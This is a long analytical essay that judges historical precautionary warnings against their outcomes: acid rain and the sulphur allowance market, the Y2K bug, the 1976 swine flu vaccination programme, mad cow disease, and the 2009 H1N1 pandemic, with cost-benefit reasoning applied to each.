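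NAPAP's follow-up assessment, which Congress wanted by 1996, reached a similar conclusion. Most forests were not known to have suffered, but sulphur and nitrogen had harmed some highly sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. The assessment also made a properly conditional forecast that the harm might spread to more forests if the pollution continued. Hansen and Tickner rely on this assessment to classify acid rain as a real risk that critics had wrongly called a false alarm. They are right to reject the critics' claim that acid rain posed little or no threat, but harm to mountain spruce and fir does not support a forecast that forests in general would die.

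### The sulphur market and what it achieved

The 1990 law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting coal-burning generating units, and from 2000 almost every large fossil-fuel plant. The government gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and reduced the total over time. A plant that could cut pollution cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not, or save them. The fine for emitting without an allowance was $2,000 a ton, and nearly all companies complied. Emissions from power stations had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

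Opponents also made alarming forecasts. The Bangor Daily News reported critics' claims that severe controls could cost as much as $5 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's actual cost at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, well below official forecasts. Trading saved at least 15%, and perhaps as much as 90%, compared with more rigid regulation. Cheap low-sulphur coal also lowered the cost, and would have done the same under some other policies. A forecast of a policy's cost, like a forecast of disaster, depends on which response it assumes. The critics' $5 billion was for severe controls, which were not necessarily the ones Congress chose.

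Lakes and soils recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. Acid had washed calcium and other neutralising minerals out of the soil, and weathering rock replaces them only gradually. Sulphur stored in the soil also kept leaking into streams after less was falling from the sky. A before-and-after comparison therefore understates how much the programme helped lakes. Without the cuts, lakes in sensitive areas would probably have become more acidic, so even a lake whose acidity stayed the same may have benefited.

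By far the largest measured benefit was to people's health. Sulphur dioxide turns into fine sulphate particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, which people breathe deep into their lungs. When the law passed, some economists expected its benefits to roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, more than 95% of which came from the health effects of less fine-particle pollution, mainly fewer deaths. The benefits to ecosystems alone were probably worth less than the programme cost, though at least one study found otherwise.

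These totals depend on how many deaths researchers attribute to the particles and the dollar value economists place on preventing each one. If cleaner air prevented 10,000 deaths a year and economists valued preventing each at $7 million, the benefit would be $70 billion a year. Even with large errors in these estimates, the benefits would still exceed the costs, because the lowest estimate of the benefits is about 30 times the highest estimate of the costs.

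Schmalensee and Stavins say the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason", but they go slightly too far in calling the health benefits completely unanticipated. NAPAP's 1990 draft mentioned health problems in people who breathed acidic aerosols, and in 1981 Der Spiegel had connected sulphur dioxide with bronchitis and with the London smog of 1952, which killed about 4,000 people in three days. Still, few people had realised how many deaths fine particles caused at ordinary concentrations, and most of the evidence came in the decade after the law passed. The sulphur cuts almost certainly prevented a great many deaths, but the forest scientists had not predicted this benefit, and it does not make their forecasts of forest death any more accurate.

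## Comparing those who prepared with those who did not: the Y2K bug

The year 2000 bug, or Y2K bug, allows closer comparisons than acid rain did. It was a fault in the way computers handled dates, and every country faced it within about a day, often with the same makes of equipment. But some had spent far more than others on repairs. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, pointed out three weeks before the date change that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing, so at least one group had to be wrong.

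### The fault and the repairs

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 such a program could correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000 the same calculation would give 00 − 50 = −50. Loeb (2026) explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* that the program might then keep working, fill a database with wrong numbers or stop, and that it was nearly impossible to predict which. Comparing dates caused problems before 2000. In 1997 a card machine might treat a card expiring in 00 as 97 years out of date.

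Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. American data standards of 1968 and 1971 then helped make them normal. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, responded in 1971 by advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years, which Loeb considers the first published warning. In 1979 Bemer added that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Both warnings were accurate and modest, but they had little effect for years. In 1986 Anderson was working for a British bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. Anderson's boss warned that the software would begin to fail in 1999, first with 180-day deposits. Senior managers replied angrily that the board had approved the plan, and the bank later spent a large sum on repairs.

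Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, describes the main repair methods in his Gresham College lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The most thorough was to expand every year to four digits, but programmers then had to change the stored data and every connected system too. "Windowing" was cheaper. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, it would give the right age for someone born in 1950 but treat someone born in 1915 as not yet born. It would also misread dates after 2019, when the window ends. Many companies replaced their old systems instead. Some organisations that started late set their computers' clocks back, which delayed the fault without fixing it.

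Nobody knows what all this cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's inquiry, collected several estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
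| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a research and consulting firm | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

These figures are rough. Many organisations estimated their costs by multiplying their lines of code by a price per line, often one dollar, but Thomas reports that the actual price eventually fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. Some of the money also paid for new equipment that organisations would otherwise have bought later.

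### Three claims in one alarm

The public alarm combined three claims. The first was that business software, such as payroll and billing systems, would miscalculate. The second was that embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical equipment and factory machinery, would fail. The third and most frightening was that each failure would cause others until power, banking or transport stopped.

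Robert Bennett, the senator who chaired the committee, made the third claim in June 1998. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999), he thought every organisation in America might fix its own computers and still have major problems. The result could be "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. Others were more definite. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. In July 1998, Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at 5%, lesser but significant disruption at 15%, disruption caused by business failures abroad at 60%, and no measurable economic damage at 20%.

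John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, said in January 2000 that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. A quiet New Year in places that had done the work could not refute this claim, because it was about what would have happened without that work. Places that did little are a better test.

### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

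The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepts that repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that organisations wasted most of what they spent specifically on Y2K.

Quiggin's main comparison is with Italy. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated later that year that only 20% of Italians thought the problem was serious. In November, Taskforce 2000, a British campaign group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. But Italy had no serious breakdown. Small firms and schools that had repaired nothing, including many in English-speaking countries, also reopened in January with few problems.

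Quiggin thinks the answer was already clear in 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems were handling the new dates, and nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical failures had been reported in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that there would be none in 2000 either.

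That calculation is too confident. A year could pass with no critical failures even if up to about three were expected, so Gartner's ratio would allow five or six in 2000. The early start of the financial year also tested accounting software but not chips that used only the current date. And the evidence came late, after about three-quarters of the money had been spent. By International Data Corporation's figures, Americans spent only $34 billion of their $134 billion in 1999.

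Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which means waiting until a fault appears and then repairing it, as organisations do with most software bugs. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that must work continuously, such as aircraft navigation. The American government's final report gives some support to this approach. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

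Quiggin blames the overspending mainly on incentives. Managers who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if anything broke, while those who repaired everything were safe, because they could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Lawsuits made this imbalance worse, particularly in the United States, because jurors could easily understand the bug and had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk, whereas nobody sued an organisation for spending too much. Auditors added to the pressure by telling companies to have their critical systems certified. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

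These incentives would have produced heavy spending whether the danger was large or small, so the size of the response is poor evidence of the size of the danger. But the incentives don't show that the danger was small.

### The replies, tested against the comparators

Defenders of the repairs have good evidence from tests that engineers ran before making them. Thomas gives many examples. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried the same thing in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Visa found that 10% of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35% needed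 fixing.

These tests prove that the faults were real, but not that anyone had to fix them in advance. Anderson helped to run Cambridge University's Y2K programme, which covered more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges whose work included treating patients, running particle accelerators, flying aircraft and housing students. None of the bugs the programme found would have had a serious effect, even if left until January 2000. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, staff could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson published this in December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. But the university did not run a national bank or a tax system. The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax authority, spent £30 million on repairs and thought that a failure might have cost up to ten times as much. At £300 million, the repairs were worth paying for if the chance of that failure without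 them was above 10%.

Another reply is that people who did nothing benefited from other people's repairs. The Conversation argues that software companies sent patches worldwide, and Thomas adds that late starters could use cheap tools that earlier ones had paid to develop. Anderson's audit supports this, since suppliers had provided patches for all the university's major equipment that needed them. Anderson thought they would otherwise have been sued, so the lawsuits that Quiggin blames for waste may also have helped protect Italy. Italy's quiet New Year is therefore weaker evidence against the hazard than it first appears, as in the calculation for comparators that share in others' repairs.

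Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited for patches too. That is a fair criticism of organisations that used standard software, but somebody had to find the faults and write the patches. A supplier's patch also could not repair a program that a bank had written for itself.

Defenders also say that other countries depended less on computers. This may explain why very poor countries escaped, but it is a weak explanation for Italy or South Korea. Quiggin adds that countries with old mainframe computers should have suffered most. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests, so it is an example of less preparation rather than none. Thomas reproduces figures that put 1999 Y2K spending at $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the Americans had started earlier. Guenier (2000), in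 *Y2K aftermath*, points out that Italy's large corporations had not ignored the problem, even if its government was less active.

Some failures also went unreported. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, had told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. Senator Bennett thought that many people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. There were probably thousands of hidden failures, but they must have been small or brief, because a company could not have hidden something as large as a national power cut. These unreported failures help to show that the bug was real, but they also suggest that many organisations could cope by fixing faults as they appeared.

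Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, compares those who did little to prepare with an uninsured homeowner who is lucky that the house does not burn down. Luck could explain one homeowner's escape, but it is a poor explanation when millions of small firms and several industrial countries all avoid serious harm. Either the danger to them was small or something else was protecting them. Guenier partly concedes this, saying that the bug was perhaps not as big a threat as it seemed.

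### Business software: a vindicated warning

The claim that business software would miscalculate was correct. The Senate committee listed hundreds of faults, though it could not verify each one or be sure the date change had caused it. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if the customer had rented a film for 100 years.

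A much more serious error occurred in Sheffield, where a hospital computer estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from 4 January 2000 the computer calculated ages wrongly. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 women received results that wrongly put them at low risk. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff noticed that the results looked odd but assumed that a different mix of women was coming for tests, and nobody found the fault until 24 May.

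The main weakness of fix on failure, as this case shows, is that somebody has to notice the failure. A customer will complain about a bill for $91,250, but a plausible wrong number can do harm unnoticed for months. Organisations therefore had good reason to test medical and financial calculations in advance, even when they could easily have handled a breakdown of the same computer.

But errors on this scale were rare, and the wider economic damage did not occur even where firms had prepared less. The Senate committee reported malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned much harder. The two surveys may have counted different things, so the difference is not proof that preparation cut failures by two-thirds. Still, the malfunctions in France did not cause a visible crisis.

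### Embedded chips: mostly a false alarm

In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The British government estimated that there were about seven billion embedded systems in the world in 1996. With that many systems, a 2% failure rate would mean 140 million failures, and a 0.001% rate would mean 70,000.

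Part of the difference may come from what people counted as a failure. Many devices that failed a Y2K test would only have printed the wrong date, and others did not use the date at all. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a year 2000 problem. A faulty controller might undercook food, so Kraft could not dismiss even three, but it had to check hundreds of harmless ones to find them.

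Quiggin also made the good point that changing a battery often resets a device's clock, so a machine that needed the correct date to run would already have broken down many times. But Quiggin was wrong to infer from the lack of publicity that earlier date errors had all been minor. Thomas quotes an account of an aluminium plant whose whole control system shut down because it could not handle the 366th day of 1996, a leap year. The shutdown damaged equipment and stopped production for a long time.

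The countries that did little to prepare are most informative about chips. Patches could protect an Italian office from faulty software, but many faulty chips could be fixed only by replacing the device, so these countries must still have had most of their original chips on 1 January. Some did fail. About 900 families in South Korea lost their heating, and three dialysis machines in Egypt stopped until technicians fixed them. Some operators had extra staff ready or switched to manual control, which would have limited the harm. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the Senate committee recorded mostly minor faults in systems that did not affect safety. Nothing like the widespread collapse that people had feared happened, so the alarm about chips was false in general, though not for every machine.

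### Cascading failure: wrong about the laggards, otherwise untested

People who feared a cascade often expected it to start in countries that had not prepared. Anderson's forecast of a 60% chance of disruption from abroad was of this kind, and it failed because the faults in those countries stayed local and did not spread to the countries that had made repairs. The Senate committee's list includes cascading failures on power lines in Pakistan, but it doesn't establish that the date bug caused them.

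Thomas gives two explanations. The largest companies, which linked the main supply chains, had repaired their systems. Those chains were also looser than people had thought, with enough alternatives to work around a breakdown. The first explanation implies that the repairs averted a disaster, and the second that there was much less to avert.

An earlier event favours the second. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate, in the City of London, wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days. Anderson found no report of any firm going out of business as a result, although computer companies had long promoted research claiming that most firms would not survive the loss of their computers. But those firms could buy new equipment and hire help from elsewhere. If systems at thousands of banks and power companies had failed on the same morning,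 they would all have needed the same programmers.

No rich country's big banks and electricity companies left their systems alone, so no comparison can settle what would have happened if they had. Koskinen's forecast of what would happen without further repairs is therefore untested. The evidence from smaller organisations suggests that his forecast was exaggerated, but it doesn't show that large banks could safely have waited.

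### What nobody measured

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that large organisations had to fix their critical systems. Thomas agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services. Whether organisations wasted "most" of the money depends on how much they spent on critical systems and how much on harmless equipment, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

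Repairs also caused failures. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility company installed a replacement system that could not issue accurate bills, and the company ran out of money and needed a government rescue. A full account would subtract such losses from the benefits and add the value of newer equipment and better records of each organisation's systems.

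No government produced such an account. Australia's official report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits, although the country had spent an estimated A$12 billion. The American government's report was about 30 pages long, excluding appendices, and mostly described what officials had done. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted how little discussion there was of whether the spending was justified. The usual answer was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". They saw Y2K as an unexpected use of the precautionary principle by governments and corporations that routinely opposed precaution against global warming. Quiggin's account of incentives may help explain the difference, since a company would be blamed for its own broken computers but not for a warmer climate.

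Researchers could have learned much more by taking a random sample of similar firms in several countries and recording what each had repaired, what it had spent and what went wrong afterwards. They could also have run copies of unrepaired programs with the clock set to 2000, then measured how much harm each fault did and how long it took to fix. Many organisations had already done part of this in their own tests. But Anderson found that many that had spent heavily refused to share their results, and no government collected them afterwards.

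## Judging a decision by what was known at the time: mad cow disease and swine flu

Organisations spent much of their Y2K money on equipment that would have worked anyway. That alone does not make the spending foolish, because managers had to decide before they knew which equipment would fail. A patient who has a suspicious lump removed has made a good decision, even if the lump turns out to be harmless.

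In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. In 1990 British ministers and officials assured the public that beef was safe, and 178 people in Britain later died of a brain disease that came from infected cattle. Neither outcome shows whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence officials had at the time.

### The cost-loss rule

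Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm exceeds C ÷ (e × L), where C is the cost of the precaution, L is the cost of the harm and e is the share of the harm the precaution would prevent.

Congress gave the 1976 swine flu programme $135 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion in illness, deaths, medical care and lost work, according to Hansen and Tickner. A fully effective programme would therefore pay for itself if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2%. If vaccination prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 4%. The 1968 pandemic cost less, at $3.9 billion, and using that figure raises the thresholds to about 3.5% and 7%.

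Most of the scientists who advised the government in March 1976 later told an inquiry commissioned by the next health secretary that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978). Most of that range is above the thresholds. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) pooled experts' estimates in a fuller calculation, published the day before vaccinations began. They found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, a programme for adults aged 25 and over was economically justified if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine, but that offering it to the whole population would not give the best return.

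The simple sum leaves out several costs. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed the programme, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal expenses probably came to about $100 million. Adding this amount raises the thresholds based on the 1957 pandemic to about 3.4% and 6.7%.

The vaccine also injured people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill, at about one in 105,000 vaccinations, and the risk of death at one in two million. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 1,900 cases and 100 deaths. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If vaccination had halved a toll of that size, it would on average have prevented more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3%. Officials did not know the exact risk from the vaccine, but they could still have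 gone ahead if they had known it.

The possibility of a much worse pandemic lowers the threshold. Suppose nine pandemics in ten cost $7 billion and the tenth costs $70 billion. The average loss is then $13.3 billion, and a fully effective programme is worth its cost even if the probability of a pandemic is only 1%. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, but officials can sometimes prepare, wait for better evidence and then decide.

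### Fort Dix and the theories of flu cycles

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infections, found swine flu virus in samples from this soldier and three others. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 probably had no antibodies against it.

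Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases of illness, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that about 19,000 people were at the camp that January, so the virus had reached less than 3% of them. Nobody found the virus spreading in nearby towns, at other army camps or abroad.

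Three ideas made the outbreak look more ominous. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to another theory, old types of flu returned after several decades, once most people with immunity had died. Experts also pointed out that a pandemic had followed every new strain they had found before.

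The evidence for all three was thin. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, 10 to 49 years apart. The argument about new strains also had a selection bias, because scientists had been able to isolate flu viruses only since the 1930s and would probably never have noticed a strain that infected a few hundred people and died out.

The warning became more certain as it moved up through the government. On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Three days later David Sencer, the agency's director, called it "a strong possibility" in a memo and recommended a programme to vaccinate everyone. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was expected to kill one million Americans that year. A disaster on that scale required the virus both to spread and to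 be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that if each had a 2% chance, the combined odds were very long; they work out at one in 2,500.

Officials repeatedly declined to give a probability. Mathews asked for one, was told it was "unknown", and reasoned that any chance above zero was enough to justify acting if the government knew in time. The cost-loss rule does not support this, since almost any disaster has a chance above zero. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, at his side.

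### Making the vaccine without using it

The decision seemed urgent because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, which would have delayed any new vaccine by months. But this deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, wanted to stockpile it and asked what evidence would lead the government to start or stop injecting people. The committee never answered. Neustadt and Fineberg regard its failure to do so as the great missed opportunity, because agreeing on that evidence in advance would have given officials a reason to reconsider later.

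Sencer had practical reasons to reject a stockpile. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, while air travel could spread flu across the country in days. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. The programme's actual speed also supports Sencer. In its best week it vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 31 weeks, although everyone would have moved faster in a visible pandemic. Alexander replied that a mild first wave might give some warning, as it had in 1918, and that vaccination could still reduce later waves.

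The value of waiting depends on how much it would save. Sencer's memo allowed $100 million for vaccine and about $35 million for everything else. Suppose a pandemic would cause a $7 billion loss and immediate vaccination would halve it. Stockpiling the vaccine would save the $35 million if no pandemic came, but if one did, a late campaign would prevent less harm. The table shows what share of the immediate campaign's protection a late campaign would have to provide for waiting to be as good a choice.

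| Chance of a pandemic | Share needed if the vaccine is harmless | Share needed if injuries and lawsuits cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 27% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% |
| 20% | 96% | 85% |

So if the vaccine was harmless, there was little to gain by waiting. The case for a stockpile rested on unknown side effects, Alexander's main concern. The trials could not have ruled out rare ones. Kilbourne mentions a trial of 3,000 people in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Even if nobody fell ill in a trial of that size, it could rule out only a risk above about one in 1,000.

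By the time injections began on 1 October, winter had passed in the Southern Hemisphere without swine flu. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and an American experiment on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Suppose an official had first put the chance of a pandemic at 10% and thought that a coming pandemic had a 30% chance of staying hidden that long. The estimate should then have fallen to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 0.93). Since the government had already bought the vaccine, the remaining $35 million was worth spending at any probability above 1%. Allowing another $100 million for injuries and lawsuits would have raised that threshold to almost 4%. Going ahead was a close decision, and officials had no agreed way of making it.

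The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, and more cases soon appeared there and in other states. The CDC compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found a much higher risk among the vaccinated, 11 times as high according to Neustadt and Fineberg. Some epidemiologists wondered whether doctors were just looking harder for cases. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a much later review, puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Swine flu was not circulating, so even a very small risk outweighed the benefit.

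Neustadt and Fineberg think the government was right to prepare but should not have injected people without clearer signs of danger. Sencer, whom the next administration replaced, and Donald Millar, who ran the programme, defended it in Sencer and Millar (2006), *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They accept that the decision to begin immunising deserves "serious question and debate", but argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That holds only if overreacting is fairly safe. Hansen and Tickner count the episode among only four confirmed regulatory false positives, but do not think the decision was obviously wrong given the science of the day. Ordering the vaccine was reasonable. The main mistake was to commit the country in March to injecting everyone, with no plan for what to do if the virus did not appear.

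### Mad cow disease: from a remote risk to no risk

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread through meat and bone meal, a feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed for cattle and sheep in 1988. The following year an expert working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that the risk to people was remote. Its main reason was that people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for about two centuries without apparent harm. But the working party added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

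In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle offal from human food, because these parts were the most likely to carry the infection. The cost-loss rule supports this decision even assuming the risk really was remote, because a small chance of a very large loss is enough to justify a cheap precaution.

The main argument for safety weakened in May 1990, when vets reported that a Siamese cat had died of a similar disease. Scrapie was not known to infect cats, so BSE might be able to infect species that scrapie could not. The absence of human cases was also weak evidence of safety, since diseases of this kind can take decades to appear. Yet that month the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras.

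These assurances depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous parts, which they did not always do. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses. Until the end of that year, processors were allowed to strip the last scraps of meat from cattle backbones by machine, which could leave nerve tissue in cheap meat products.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people, all under 42, had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease. The most likely explanation was that they had caught it from cattle with BSE. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef.

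The official inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit and that their measures were sensible, though sometimes late and badly enforced. According to the inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not lie, because it believed the risk to people was remote. But it was so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. Officials published new scientific findings as they emerged, but the inquiry found that they never told the public that BSE now seemed more likely to infect humans.

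The reassurance also weakened the precautions. The government had not explained the possible danger to the people carrying out the offal ban, and the inquiry concluded that many of them believed BSE did not threaten human life, which affected how rigorously they applied the rules. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule is only for show has little reason to make sure every piece of spinal cord is removed.

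Some accounts of the report were harsher. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported that the government had appeared to "sedate" the public. Hansard (2001) records an MP saying in a Commons debate that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health. A minister can mislead people without lying, as Dorrell did when he said that there was "no conceivable risk from beef". He later regretted saying so, as BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reported. Southwood's group had described the risk as remote, not zero, so his statement would have been unjustified even if nobody had died.

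### Forecasts from 70 deaths to 136,000

Some critics of the government made the opposite mistake. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds, warned in 1990 that Britain might lose a generation of people if the worst fears came true. After the 1996 announcement, one British team estimated in 1997 that between 75 and 80,000 people would die, and another estimated in 2000 that between 70 and 136,000 would.

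The ranges were so wide because nobody knew how long the disease took to develop. Suppose that 20 people have fallen ill within ten years of being exposed. The final total will be 40 if half of all infected people become ill in that time, but 20,000 if only one in 1,000 does. The early cases fit both totals, so researchers have to wait and see how many more people fall ill. As the years passed without a steep rise in cases, researchers lowered their upper limits to a few thousand and then a few hundred.

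Annual deaths in Britain peaked at 28 in 2000. The total is now 178, and the last known British patient died in 2016. The highest forecast was more than 700 times too high, but it was the upper end of a range, and the true figure fell near the bottom of that range. Such a wide range honestly reflected how little was known, though it was not much use for planning. Newspapers that reported only the top figure presented it as a prediction, which the researchers had not made.

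The small death toll does not vindicate the ministers. By one estimate, about 450,000 infected cattle entered the human food supply before the offal ban, and another 280,000 by the end of 1995. Luckily, people proved hard to infect, but nobody knew that in 1990. The ban probably also prevented an unknown number of deaths by removing the most infectious tissue from food before the cattle epidemic peaked in 1992.

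A few more deaths are still possible. Nearly all the genetically tested patients had a version of the prion gene that about 40% of British people share, and people with other versions may take longer to fall ill. Researchers who examined 32,441 stored appendices found abnormal prion protein in 16, or about one in 2,000. They later found it in a few appendices from people who had probably never been exposed to BSE, so it is unclear what the protein's presence means. A large second wave becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

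### The 2009 pandemic and its critics

In April 2009 scientists identified another new H1N1 flu virus of swine origin in Mexico and the United States. Early reports from Mexico suggested that it was killing many young adults. Unlike the Fort Dix virus, it spread quickly. By 11 June, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that day that most patients had mild symptoms and that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity.

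The WHO's declaration of a pandemic triggered contracts that some governments had signed to buy vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. British officials planned for a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and 457 people in the country had died by March 2010.

Critics accused the WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible. A description on its website had included the words "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which staff removed in May 2009. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story argued that a virus then appeared, "as luck had it", that met the new definition but not the old one. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that the WHO denied changing its definition. The WHO was right about its formal criteria, which had been based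 on how widely a virus was spreading, not how severe it was. But people who had read the website could reasonably expect a pandemic to be deadly.

The more serious charge was that drug companies had influenced the response. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling flu drugs had done paid work for companies that made such drugs, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The WHO was also keeping secret the names of the committee members advising it on the pandemic. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, criticised this secrecy and said that governments had wasted large sums and caused unjustified fear.

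The WHO commissioned a review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the 1978 report on swine flu. In 2011 it found shortcomings but "no evidence of malfeasance", according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. It also warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The review was not fully independent, because the WHO had set it up, and a lack of proof does not excuse undisclosed payments. But the charge that the WHO had invented a pandemic fails because the virus had spread across the world and the written criteria required a declaration whatever the advisers' connections. The real weakness was in the criteria, which could trigger large purchases without anyone having to judge how dangerous the virus was.

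Many critics relied on the number of confirmed deaths from the 2009 pandemic, about 18,500 worldwide. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* lists this figure beside one million deaths for the 1968 pandemic and 50 million for 1918. The comparison is misleading because the older figures are estimates of all deaths, while the 2009 figure includes only patients who tested positive. The same table gives an estimate of 8,870 to 18,300 deaths for the United States alone, which cannot have had about half or more of the world's deaths.

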